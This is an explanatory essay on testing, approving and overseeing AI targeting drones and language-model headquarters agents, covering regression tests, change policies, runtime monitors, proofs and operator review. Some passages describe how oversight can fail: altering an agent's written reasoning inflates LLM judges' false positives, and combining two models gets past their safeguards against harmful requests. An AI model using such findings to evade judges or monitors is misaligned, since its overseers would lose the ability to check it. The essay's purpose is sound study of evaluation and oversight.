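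Finally, a system with a memory can change through use alone, even if nobody declares a new version. For example, a headquarters agent that remembers a false report from one village may discount a true report from the same village a week later.

Some of these changes are easier to notice than others. The army can detect a new model, camera or library from parts lists and file fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if the file does. It will learn about the cages only through reports from the front, and about changes in the agent's memory only if someone checks it.

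### How a better model can lose an old skill

If developers retrain the recogniser only on new pictures from the front, nothing in the training penalises mistakes on the old ones. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes how a network that learns new classes without data from the old ones loses what it had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Developers can mix the old pictures back in, but this only partly solves the problem. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained an image classifier on half of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They then trained a new model from scratch on all 1,000 and compared the two on the categories they shared. When the new model had the same network design, the error rate on those categories rose from 25.6 to 28.4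 per cent. With a larger network, it fell to 22.3 per cent. Yet on 6.1 per cent of the test images, the old model was right and the larger new one was wrong. The lower overall error rate implies that the larger model corrected the old one on about 9.4 per cent of the images.

Researchers call a case that the system got right before a change and gets wrong after it a negative flip. Ricci and colleagues explain many negative flips by the margin, which is the gap between the score for the correct label and the highest score for any other. Margins shrink when new labels add competing scores. In one of their demonstrations, adding dogs interfered with the recognition of cats. If the small army asks its supplier to add self-propelled howitzers, some tanks may start to score higher as howitzers than as tanks. Ricci and colleagues' training method, which protects the old margins, cut negative flips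 with the larger network from 6.1 per cent to between 3.5 and 3.8 per cent, but it requires training an extra model.

Military recognition systems have a similar problem. In *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning For Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), networks learned to identify targets in radar images one new class at a time, from five examples each. Their performance dropped by 10 to 20 per cent. Some of this drop may not be forgetting, since choosing among more classes is harder. *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (2025) found that object detectors retrained in stages still located objects well but became much worse at naming them. A drone with this fault might locate a tank but label it a lorry. Testers who recorded only whether the drone had found the vehicle would miss the fault.

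Here is how an update might look on the small army's 1,000 withheld tank pictures, after the supplier has added winter images to the training data:

| Withheld images | Number | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer farmland | 700 | 679 (97%) | 681 (97%) |
| Tree lines | 200 | 170 (85%) | 156 (78%) |
| Snow | 100 | 40 (40%) | 72 (72%) |
| All | 1,000 | 889 (89%) | 909 (91%) |

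The supplier can truthfully advertise an improvement. But a brigade fighting along tree lines in July would be better off with the old version.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals of which answers had got worse after updates to fairly small language models. No signal worked best everywhere. The new model's own confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, it more often helped to compare the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer. Some signals remained useful even when the correct answers were unknown, so a user could send doubtful cases back to the old model, though Sheng and Lu present this only as a proof of concept. The army still has to run the regression test, repeating earlier tests after a change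 to see whether anything has got worse.

### Three flights per version

If the supplier issues a new version every month and the army spreads its 40 flights over the year, each version gets about three. Three flights without a failure show only that the version is at least 37 per cent reliable, at 95 per cent confidence, because $0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.37$. A drone that missed half its targets would pass such a test one time in eight.

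This calculation gives no weight to flights with earlier versions, which is too harsh because the airframe, motor and warhead may not have changed. The army could instead discount old flights. If each update leaves them with 80 per cent of their previous value, the flights of all twelve versions count as about 16 flights of the current version by the end of the year, and 16 clean flights support 83 per cent reliability. However, the 80 per cent is a judgement, and one bad update could make it badly wrong.

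The army might settle for a more modest aim, which is to find out whether the new version is worse than the old one. Even this takes many trials if each version flies its own set. To detect a fall in the success rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of trials needed for each version is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, so it detects a real fall of this size four times out of five. To detect a fall from 90 to 85 per cent, the test needs about 680 trials per version. Flying them would use up more than twice as many drones as the army is buying, but a computer could run them on recorded data overnight.

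### Running both versions on the same pictures

The army needs fewer pictures if it tests both versions on the same ones, since neither version will look worse just because it happened to get more pictures with snow. Pictures that both get right, or both get wrong, don't show which version is better, so the comparison depends on the pictures that only one version gets right. The psychologist and statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947.

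Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of cases needed. If $d$ is the share of pictures on which exactly one version is right, and $\delta$ is the fall to be detected, it comes to

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

| Share of pictures on which the versions disagree | Pictures needed to detect a fall from 90% to 85% |
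|---|---|
| 22% (failures of the two versions are unrelated) | 683 |
| 15% | 464 |
| 11.3% (correlation of 0.5) | 347 |
| 8% | 244 |
| 5% (the new version repeats every old failure and adds others) | 150 |

Across 40 published comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that the shared-case method reduced the number of cases needed by a median factor of 2.15. A planner should calculate the sample size with a formula designed for shared cases. Several standard calculators report the sample size for separate groups, and Kotawala shows that reducing their answer to allow for the correlation can give half the number needed.

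In the example above, suppose the new version got 20 tree-line pictures wrong that the old one had got right, and got six right that the old one had got wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. An analyst who treated the two scores as separate samples of 200 would put the chance at 7 per cent and might dismiss the fall as noise.

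The formula can also give the smallest fall that a test of a given size will usually catch. A simpler version of it appears in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026):

$$\text{smallest fall} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If the two versions of the recogniser disagree on a tenth of the pictures, a test on 1,000 pictures will usually detect a fall of about three percentage points. With only 40 pictures, the fall would usually have to be at least about 14 points for the test to detect it. The army cannot repeat a flight exactly, but it can record the camera's video on every flight and run both versions on it afterwards.

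Kübler and colleagues used McNemar's idea to detect drops as small as 0.3 per cent in language models. They recommend leaving out cases that are unlikely to flip, and cut one large set of questions by almost half while keeping most of those that did flip. The small army should be more cautious about leaving cases out, because Kübler and colleagues were mainly concerned with changes meant to make the same model run faster, such as storing its numbers less precisely. Ricci and colleagues note that retraining can also break cases that the old model got right with high confidence, so the army should keep some easy pictures in its test set.

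If the army runs regression tests on eight conditions after each of twelve updates, it makes 96 comparisons, and about five will raise a false alarm even if nothing has got worse. That is acceptable if an alarm only means that someone looks at the pictures. If the army compares each version only with the one before, a series of one-point falls could pass unnoticed and add up to 12 points in a year, so it should also compare each new version with the one it originally approved. If it tells the supplier which pictures the system got wrong, the supplier can train on them, and the test set is no longer independent. The army should report the kind of failure, keep the pictures to itself and add new ones to the test set.

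These images must also be independent of each other, or the army must correct for clustering as before. Even then, recorded images can only show whether the recogniser still recognises what it could before. Video from the old camera does not show how it will perform with a new one, and last year's images cannot test it on tanks in cages because they contain none.

### Four policies for change

The simplest policy is to freeze the model. The drone's 40 flights then remain evidence about the recogniser in every drone, as long as the army also freezes the camera and the software that runs it. However, the recogniser does not improve while the enemy adapts.

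Another policy is to approve certain kinds of change in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medical devices. A manufacturer must normally apply again when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative. The manufacturer submits a plan with its original application, setting out the changes it intends to make, their likely effects, and how it will develop, test and introduce them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

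The small army could write such a plan into its contract. It might let the supplier retrain the recogniser on new pictures of vehicles already on the approved list, using the same network design and camera, provided the new version passes the army's regression test. Adding a type of target or lowering the score at which the drone attacks would need new approval. The comparison with medicine is limited because an enemy, unlike a tumour, can learn how the system works and cover its vehicles with netting. The FDA also has its own reviewers to judge a manufacturer's plan, while in a small army the same officer may have to write the plan and judge it.

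The army could also retest in proportion to the change. The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to state what testing each retraining needs, track versions of the data and the model, and relate changes in performance to earlier tests. It also tells testers to automate regression tests as far as possible, which suits an army with few staff. How much testing is needed also depends on the kind of system. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, worried that the Pentagon would move too slowly if it tested personnel software like a weapon. It is hard to judge how big a change is before testing it. A supplier may call an update minor because it changed few lines of code, even though the recogniser's behaviour has changed a great deal.

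Finally, the army could let the drone learn in the field within fixed limits. Richard and colleagues describe designs that freeze the parts responsible for action and let others adapt. The drone might adjust its camera exposure to local light within a tested range, while its target list and attack threshold stayed fixed. This works only if the army has tested the drone at the edges of that range. Letting the recogniser learn at the front would be much harder to justify, because each drone could become a version that nobody had tested.

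| Policy | Main cost to a small army | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | Little retesting | The recogniser goes stale |
| Approve kinds of change in advance | Careful drafting before signature | The plan permits a change that turns out to be harmful |
| Retest in proportion to the change | A permanent set of test images and some flights each year | Someone misjudges how big a change is |
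| Permit field learning inside limits | Tests across the whole permitted range | Drones drift apart, or the limits are too loose |

For the drone, the army could freeze the recogniser between quarterly releases, approve routine retraining in advance and test other changes in proportion to their size. It has little reason to let the recogniser learn in the field, because that part chooses what to attack.

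### The case against freezing

The military objection to freezing a system is that an enemy can adapt within weeks. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told an audience at the Center for a New American Security that updates may come in "hours and days, not months and years". Without updates, he said, a system goes stale or the adversary corrupts it, and it can become worse than having no AI. He doubted that every update could go back to a central test site during a war, and suggested training people to test AI in fighting units.

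The army cannot wait a season for each update, but it can shorten the approval, because a frozen model needs to stay fixed only between approved versions. Suppose new camouflage has cut the hit rate from 90 to 60 per cent, and an update should restore it. Holding the update back for two days keeps the hit rate 30 percentage points lower for those two days. If the army instead installs the update untested, and it lowers the hit rate by a further 20 points for the month it takes someone to notice, the loss is ten times as great. If the test would catch the fault, a two-day delay is worthwhile when more than about one update in ten is that bad. If the test takes only half a day, the threshold falls to one in 40. These figures count only missed targets, so any risk of wrongful strikes strengthens the case for waiting.

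Shanahan called it risky to rush systems out for fear of losing to China, because users would find on the battlefield that the systems did not work as intended. Schmidt and Guertin, the last two directors of the Pentagon's operational testing office before its 2025 cuts, propose a compromise in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025). They want frontline units to try small updates alongside proven systems, but always in "a controlled and reversible way". The army could load a new version onto ten drones, keep the old one on the rest and compare the recordings. A couple of trained soldiers with a laptop and the withheld images could run the regression test near the front. But they would answer to a commander who wants the drones flying that night, so someone outside the unit should set the pass mark.

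### Agents that change without a new version

All of these policies assume that the army knows when the system has changed. Richard and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for headquarters agents. They reviewed 240 test practices and identified eight assumptions: testers can bound the system's behaviour, specify its inputs and fix the set of tools it connects to; repeated trials are draws from a stable process; evidence stays valid until someone declares a change; the objective stays the same; tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole; and a person can supervise the result. An agent built on a language model weakens all eight, whereas a frozen target recogniser satisfies several of them reasonably well.

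Any calculation that counts successes depends on the assumption that trials are stable, called repeatability. An agent works through many steps, each of which depends on the one before. If each of 50 steps has a 98 per cent chance of going the same way as last time, the whole run repeats only 36 per cent of the time. Two headquarters could give the agent the same problem and receive different plans, even if neither made a mistake. So testers have to run each task many times and report the spread of results as well as the average. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

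Evidence currency is the assumption that a test result holds until someone declares a change. One example is an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch officer to the next. The agent passes on its own inferences along with the observations, and the new officer cannot tell them apart. Those inferences also influence what the agent does next, so the test evidence goes out of date even though nobody has changed the software and no rule requires a retest. Freezing the memory would keep the evidence valid, but the agent would lose the continuity that the navy wanted from it.

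Objective stability means the system still pursues the objective it was tested on. Suppose an agent moves ammunition supply above medical evacuation in its priority list. It may have responded correctly to new intelligence, or it may have misread the commander's intent. The new list looks the same in both cases, so testers need to know why the agent changed it.

Adding a component can also invalidate earlier test results. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two language models each complied with less than 3 per cent of harmful requests when attacked separately. An attacker who used both together succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and did not test a headquarters system, but it shows why approving each agent separately is not enough.

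They do not conclude that agents are untestable. They think that several narrower claims can still be supported if the methods mature. The army would give up the claim that "the planning agent is reliable" and try to show that:

- the agent is acceptable for one bounded task, such as proposing supply routes for a single brigade from named databases;
- testers can recognise an unsafe plan from the steps the agent took, even when its final answer looks fine;
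- a separate program checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before the agent can carry them out;
- the variation between runs stays within a stated range.

A small army could cheaply use another language model to judge an agent's steps, but Richard and colleagues consider such judges better for exploring and sorting results than for certification. They report research in which altering an agent's written reasoning, while leaving its actions unchanged, raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent.

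For an agent with a memory, they suggest keeping a copy exactly as the testers approved it. The army could run a sample of recent tasks through both the copy and the agent in service, and investigate any difference in their answers larger than the normal variation between runs. Testers can change items in the memory, keeping everything else the same, to find out whether it caused the difference. Storing the copy costs little, but someone needs time to record the tasks and compare the answers.

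The evidence for all this is thinner than 240 practices might suggest. The practices come from official documents, which may leave out classified or informal ways that armed forces already handle some of these problems. Richard and colleagues also held a dozen interviews, but they chose the interviewees through personal contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common any practice is. Many of the proposed remedies come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them under headquarters conditions. The point about memory, however, does not depend on the interviews, because it follows from how such agents work.

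### An expiry rule for the drone

Richard and colleagues recommend managing the remaining uncertainty by defining expiry conditions and naming an owner. The army could attach the following rule, with illustrative numbers, to its approval of the drone.

| Event | What happens to the approval | What the army needs to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| The file fingerprint does not match the approved version | That drone may not fly | Reload the approved file |
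| New software library or processor, same parameters | Updated drones lose approval; the rest keep it | Replay all withheld images and make two flights |
| Retrained recogniser, same camera and list of targets | Only the old version is approved | Compare it with the current and original versions on at least 350 independent images per main condition; pass a separate limit on civilian vehicles; make four flights |
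| New camera or new type of target | The existing approval does not cover the change | New images and at least 20 flights |
| Reports of new camouflage or decoys, or five misses in a block of 20 launches | Approval for the affected conditions ends after 14 days | Imitate the change, film it and test the recogniser against it |
| A suspected strike on a civilian vehicle | Approval to search for targets without an operator stops at once | Find the cause and repeat the civilian-vehicle tests |
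| Twelve months pass, or a season begins that the army has not tested | Approval ends for all conditions, or for that season | Review the year's records and fly in the missing conditions |

The four flights after retraining check that the new file works with the rest of the drone. They have a 94 per cent chance of revealing a fault that makes half the flights fail, but they cannot establish reliability, since four clean flights support a reliability figure of only 47 per cent. If every flight used up a drone, quarterly updates would cost €640,000 a year and monthly ones €1.92 million, almost a sixth of the purchase price. These costs are a reason to install fewer updates or to recover most of the test drones.

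The limit of five misses in 20 is also a compromise. A drone that is still 90 per cent reliable would reach it in about one block out of 23, while one that had fallen to 70 per cent would reach it in about three blocks out of four. Soldiers will not always know why a drone missed, so the army should count every miss first and look for the cause afterwards.

One officer who does not command the drone units should be responsible for the rule. A commander may have good reasons to use a drone after its approval has ended, for example when the only alternative is to send soldiers forward. The rule could allow this for up to 14 days if the commander records in writing which evidence is out of date and accepts responsibility for the risk.

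## Can restricted use and runtime safeguards make up for missing tests?

An army that has tested its drone in only a few conditions can restrict the drone to those conditions. If all 40 of the small army's flights are over open farmland in clear daylight, and all succeed, the zero-failure rule supports a reliability of 92.8 per cent in those conditions. The flights provide no evidence about how the drone performs in snow, at dusk or over villages, so the army would have to fight with something else in those cases. The army expects clear weather and open ground on 80 per cent of its missions, but on only 45 per cent in a winter war.

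### Keeping to a narrow envelope

A narrow approval helps only if commanders respect it. If a share $x$ of launches takes place outside the tested conditions, and the army assumes the worst about those launches, its evidence supports an overall reliability of

$$0.928\,(1-x)$$

That is 84 per cent if one launch in ten breaks the rule, and 65 per cent if three in ten do. Little public evidence shows how often commanders keep to such limits in war. A commander who sees an enemy column at dusk, with 20 drones in the lorry, has a strong reason to launch them anyway. In 1991, the Patriot crew at Dhahran kept its battery running far longer than the designers intended.

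The army can build some of the limits into the drone, so that the warhead will not arm outside a mapped area, before sunrise or in poor light. This requires only a satellite receiver, a clock and a light sensor, although a jammer can mislead the receiver. But no instrument on the drone can detect whether the enemy has invented a new kind of camouflage.

The recogniser's scores are also an unreliable sign of whether it has left its envelope, because a network can give high scores even to a picture unlike anything in its training. Engineers can add a separate detector that flags unfamiliar pictures or predicts when the network's error will grow. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) includes a demonstration with a system trained only on afternoon data. When the system runs at noon, a monitor slows or halts it according to the system's predicted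 error. The small army would have to test such a detector like any other component, for example by counting how many of the army's snow pictures it flags.

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an essay on military ethics, argues that testers can generalise less from each result with AI-enabled weapons than with conventional ones, so they find it harder to identify the settings to which they should confine a weapon. "Open farmland in daylight" seems like a single condition to a soldier, but the recogniser may work over wheat and fail over ploughed earth. Testers therefore need to fly over varied ground even when use is restricted to a narrow set of conditions.

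### A plain controller behind the learned one

Engineers can also let the learned component fail and try to limit the damage. A runtime monitor watches the system in use and triggers a safe fallback when the system reaches a limit. In the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, a trusted controller takes over when an untrusted one violates a safety property, as Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) define it. For the drone, it would have three parts:

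- a learned controller, which finds the target and steers towards it;
- a checker, which compares the drone's position, height, speed and remaining time with fixed limits many times a second;
- a plain controller, written by hand, which can only disarm the warhead, climb and fly to an empty field.

The US Air Force uses the same idea with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

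The checker does not need to know how the main controller works, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers do not have to verify the safety mechanism again when the main controller changes. This spares an army that receives a new recogniser every quarter a lot of repeated work. According to the Department of Defense, a monitor also lets testers try riskier flights, because it can bring the test vehicle back when something goes wrong. Each recovered drone can fly again, which saves the small army €40,000.

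Setting the limits is harder than it looks, because the checker has to act while there is still time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it is no longer safe. A drone approaching the edge of its permitted area has the same problem. At speed $v$ and bank angle $\phi$, its turning radius is

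$$r=\frac{v^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 40 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, that comes to 163 metres. If the drone also takes a second to react, it must start turning about 200 metres before the boundary. A tailwind of ten metres per second would carry it roughly another 75 metres. A checker that waited until the drone crossed the line would therefore be nearly 300 metres late.

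The Department of Defense calls determining the safety boundary and checking it in real time a significant challenge when there are many such limits at once. The plain backup controller can also be faulty. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) proposes a version of Simplex for cyber-physical systems (computers that control machines) that does not require engineers to verify the backup beforehand. Instead, the system does more checking while it runs, which uses some of a small drone's computing power.

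A strike drone also reaches a point where no fallback works, because fifty metres from its target it has little more than a second left before impact. The checker can enforce only limits it can measure. It can reject a target that is three metres long or next to a hospital on the map, but a seven-metre tractor in a field would pass both checks. A second recogniser could serve as the checker, but it may fail on the same pictures as the first.

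### How much a monitor helps

Suppose the drone develops a dangerous fault on 10 per cent of flights, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those faults. The share of flights with an uncaught fault is then

$$0.10\times(1-0.90)=0.01$$

or 1 per cent, a tenfold improvement from a component that might need a few hundred lines of code.

However, the small army cannot show in its trials that the monitor catches 90 per cent of faults. In 40 flights it should expect only about four faults. If the monitor catches all four, the army can be 95 per cent confident only that it catches at least 47 per cent of faults. A monitor that catches half of all faults would still catch all four one time in 16. To show a 90 per cent catch rate with the same confidence, the army would need to see the monitor catch 29 faults without a miss, which would take about 290 flights and use up almost the whole purchase.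 The army could instead count the flights on which a fault got through. If there are none in 40, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the true share is at most 7.2 per cent, which is far from 1 per cent.

Engineers can get more evidence by causing faults deliberately. The Department of Defense recommends test equipment that lets testers alter sensor readings, inject software faults and override the control algorithms. An engineer using a bench with the drone's real electronics could test the checker against hundreds of false positions and sensor failures in a week. The results would cover only the kinds of fault the engineer thought of. They would also overstate the protection if the checker and the recogniser tend to fail together, as they might in fog that blinds them both.

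A monitor can also stop flights that were going well. The table shows 300 launches, with a fault on 10 per cent of them and a monitor that catches 90 per cent of faults.

| | No monitor | 2% of sound flights stopped | 10% of sound flights stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound attacks completed | 270 | 265 | 243 |
| Sound attacks broken off | 0 | 5 | 27 |
| Faults stopped | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| Faults that get through | 30 | 3 | 3 |

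In the last column, half of all alarms are false. If the army cannot recover the drones that break off, the 27 false alarms also waste €1.08 million. Whether the monitor is worthwhile depends on what the faults do. If a fault only makes the drone miss, and the army would lose the drone either way, the army gives up 27 hits and gains nothing from the monitor. If a fault sends the drone into a village or back towards its own launch team, preventing that may be well worth losing 27 hits. The small army should therefore give the monitor a few limits that protect people and not use it to prevent ordinary misses.

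Keeping false alarms down to 10 per cent of flights is hard because, at ten checks a second, a 20-minute flight involves 12,000 checks. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, and the errors are independent, about 70 per cent of flights will have at least one. To get down to 10 per cent, the rate must be about one in 114,000. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the plain controller takes over, but then the drone reacts later and needs a wider margin at the boundary. If false alarms are common, soldiers may start disconnecting the monitor.

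### Proving the small parts correct

Engineers can do better than testing for the checker and the plain controller by using formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. It works best on small pieces of hand-written code, such as a geofence that keeps the drone inside a mapped area or the logic that decides when to abort.

Suppose the abort logic has eight states, such as "searching", "armed" and "returning", and reacts to ten yes-or-no signals. That makes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 combinations, and a computer can check for each one that a safe state leads to another safe state. If they all pass and the drone starts in a safe state, it will remain in a safe state after any sequence of signals, however long the flight. Forty flights could not prove this. By contrast, the number of possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels with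 256 brightness levels has about 740,000 digits, far too many to check one by one.

Formal proofs used to be too expensive for most buyers. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties, such as the absence of memory errors on inputs up to a set size, in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

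That is good evidence that the cost is falling, though the libraries were not flight software, which must also meet deadlines and handle faulty sensors. A geofence is far smaller than many software libraries, so an army with one capable engineer could reasonably ask its supplier for a proof and check it with a second tool.

The engineer's main job would be to read what the proof claims. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two employees of a verification company, warns that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. It argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. The company sells help with this, but the point is sound. A proof that the drone stays inside the polygon in its memory does not ensure that it stays in the permitted area if an officer entered the wrong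 polygon or a jammer has shifted the drone's estimate of its position.

A proof also cannot establish that the recogniser labels images correctly. To prove that the network marks only tanks, someone would have to define a tank in terms of pixels, and the army bought a learned system because nobody could do that. Engineers can sometimes prove a narrower property, such as that a slightly brighter version of one picture gets the same label, but both labels could still be wrong.

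### Testing the person who approves

Many armies rely on an operator to catch the recogniser's mistakes, but Richard and colleagues warn that the mere presence of an operator does not prove oversight. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, struck it, no operator needed"), a Radio Svoboda article, Martyshchenko quotes a Ukrainian user who says AI targeting is appealing because the AI can spot a target from a kilometre away and put a square on it when the user may not even see it. That is a real advantage in combat, but an operator who cannot see the target cannot check whether the AI has marked it correctly.

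Human approval is another monitor, so the army has to measure how many bad marks operators reject and how many good ones. The miss rates of the automatic checker and the operator can't simply be multiplied here either, because the faults that reach the operator are the ones that looked plausible to the checker, and they may look plausible to the operator too. Suppose 1 per cent of attacks get past the checker with a fault, and operators miss a fifth of faults in general. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 0.2 per cent of attacks would still have a fault after review. But if operators approve 80 per cent of the faults that got past the checker, their review adds very little, and 0.8 per cent remain.

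When the small army tests its operators on recorded flights, it should keep the wrong marks rare, because soldiers who know that half the marks are wrong will look much harder than soldiers who expect one in 50. At one in 50, a test needs about 1,450 marks to include 29 wrong ones. Checking them at ten seconds each would take about four hours in total, or half an hour for each of eight soldiers. Even if the soldiers rejected all 29, the result would be somewhat weaker evidence than 29 independent trials, because each soldier brings the same habits to every mark.

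The test also has to allow for how little time the operator may have to decide. A drone flying at 40 metres per second that marks a tank from 500 metres away leaves about 12 seconds. Jamming may remove the choice entirely. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that Ukraine uses drones that carry out part of an attack autonomously because Russian electronic warfare can cut their links. An army that buys autonomy for this reason loses the operator's veto in the same conditions it bought the drone for. Even with a working link, an operator may simply trust the machine, as a Patriot crew did in 2003.

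### Fielding in stages

Instead of approving the whole drone at once, the army can approve one function at a time and use each stage to collect evidence for the next. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* quotes a 2021 report by Wojton and colleagues that compares this to the training of junior doctors, who do riskier work unsupervised as they gain experience. For the drone, the stages might look like this, with illustrative thresholds:

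| Stage | What the army permits | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The recogniser runs on reusable reconnaissance drones and controls nothing | 299 separate civilian vehicles, none marked as a target |
| 2 | An operator picks each target; the strike drone may finish the attack if the link fails | 61 launches with no more than two failures, counting unknown outcomes as failures |
| 3 | The drone searches a small area that scouts have found empty of civilians | A fresh review of every record so far |

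The first stage provides the most evidence for the resources it uses. Reconnaissance drones fly anyway, and each flight may pass a dozen tractors and vans in real weather. If the vehicles are different enough to count as independent, 299 without a wrong mark would put the rate of wrong marks at no more than one in 100, with 95 per cent confidence. Running the same test with strike drones, at one vehicle per flight, would use up almost the entire stock. Someone still has to look at the pictures and decide which vehicles were civilian. The reconnaissance flights also do not test the final attack, when the drone sees the vehicle from a different angle and the camera shakes.

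No stage in the table lets the drone search near a village, because the army has no affordable way to show that this would be safe.

Staged fielding makes the decision to field a system what Richard and colleagues call "a continuing act", which fits with approvals that expire. It also gives the army more chances to deceive itself, because commanders who want the drone to reach the third stage can send it against easy targets in the second. An officer outside their chain of command should therefore check that the launches match the expected mix of missions.

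### Testing in combat

Ukraine has taken this approach further than any other country and separates the stages much less. Brave1, a state body founded in April 2023, connects military units with developers and runs an online market where units choose from more than 1,000 products and buy directly. Goussac and Boulanin report that products must pass a legal and ethical review, few details of which are public. The country's digital ministry has said it does not intend to regulate AI in defence.

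Combat results reach developers directly. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article published by the US Army War College, describes developers who work close to the units and send out software updates under fire. German contractors also update their systems in Ukraine using combat feedback. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian brigade and the manufacturer TENCORE tested an AI navigation system for ground robots together on a combat mission in December 2026. An engineer who hears about a fault from the soldier who saw it may fix it within days. Ukraine also runs a points scheme, in which units submit video of their hits and exchange the points for new equipment. The scheme produces a lot of footage, but it rewards units for recording successes.

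Designs change quickly on both sides. Ruzic writes that Brave1 brings new technology into combat within weeks and the Russian maker of the Lancet strike drone responds to operators' complaints just as fast. Goussac and Boulanin note that an enemy can erase an advantage within months. Russian guided bombs, for example, became significantly more accurate during 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026).

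There is much less public evidence of how often these weapons hit their targets than of how often they fly. Bumblebee drones, which can finish an attack autonomously, had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 and have flown thousands more since, but those totals don't show how many attacks succeeded. Ruzic gives a hit rate of 77.7 per cent for the Lancet by mid-2024, but that figure is Russia's own claim.

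Suppose that figure came from videos, and that crews saved every hit but only a share $s$ of their misses. The true hit rate would be

$$\frac{0.777}{0.777+0.223/s}$$

which is 64 per cent if they saved half the misses and 47 per cent if they saved a quarter. More videos would not help. Open-source trackers have documented about 2,800 Lancet strikes, enough to make the margin of error from chance less than two percentage points, but the error from missing misses could be 30.

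The small army would face the same problem in its first campaign. Suppose it launches 100 drones and records 60 hits and ten misses, while jamming cuts the video of the other 30. Leaving out those 30 gives a hit rate of 86 per cent, but the true rate could be from 60 to 90 per cent. The army can at least establish how many drones it launched by logging every serial number before take-off. A second drone could film some of the attacks from a distance.

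Even a complete list of misses does not show why the drones missed. The cause could be the recogniser, a jammer, a gust, a tired operator or a bad battery, and the wreck is usually behind enemy lines. Engineers cannot repeat a combat flight with one thing changed, as they can in a trial. If the drone sends back its last few pictures and scores before impact, they can at least tell whether it was aiming at the right object.

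### The argument from urgency

The argument for fielding early is that people also die while a system is delayed. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that Ukraine, which is outnumbered, increasingly uses machines to hold its front line. An army in that position may have to choose between using an unproven drone now and putting a soldier in a trench. Ruzic argues that Western procurement puts too much weight on accuracy and reliability, and too little on the cost of each successful strike and the time it takes to field an improvement. Western programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment.

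The argument is strong against long delays but weaker against short ones. Suppose every week without the drones costs the small army two soldiers' lives. Suppose also that there is a 30 per cent chance of a fault that would kill ten of its own soldiers before anyone grounded the drones, and that a trial would catch this fault nine times in ten. The trial saves

$$0.30\times0.90\times10=2.7\ \text{lives}$$

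on average, so a 12-week trial, which costs 24 lives, is a terrible idea. A trial that caught the fault just as often in nine days or less would be worth the wait. Nine days is long enough for the recorded images, the electronics bench and a handful of flights. The calculation also assumes that the drone works. If it misses everything in snow, fielding it early in winter saves nobody.

Ruzic's favoured measure, cost per strike, also needs good records, because a buyer cannot calculate it without knowing the hit rate. At $30,000, the low end of its reported price, a Lancet costs about $39,000 per hit if 77.7 per cent of them hit, and about $64,000 if 47 per cent do. Ruzic also concedes that secrecy limits public checks on Russian failure rates, and that Ukraine's wartime system does not transfer to countries at peace.

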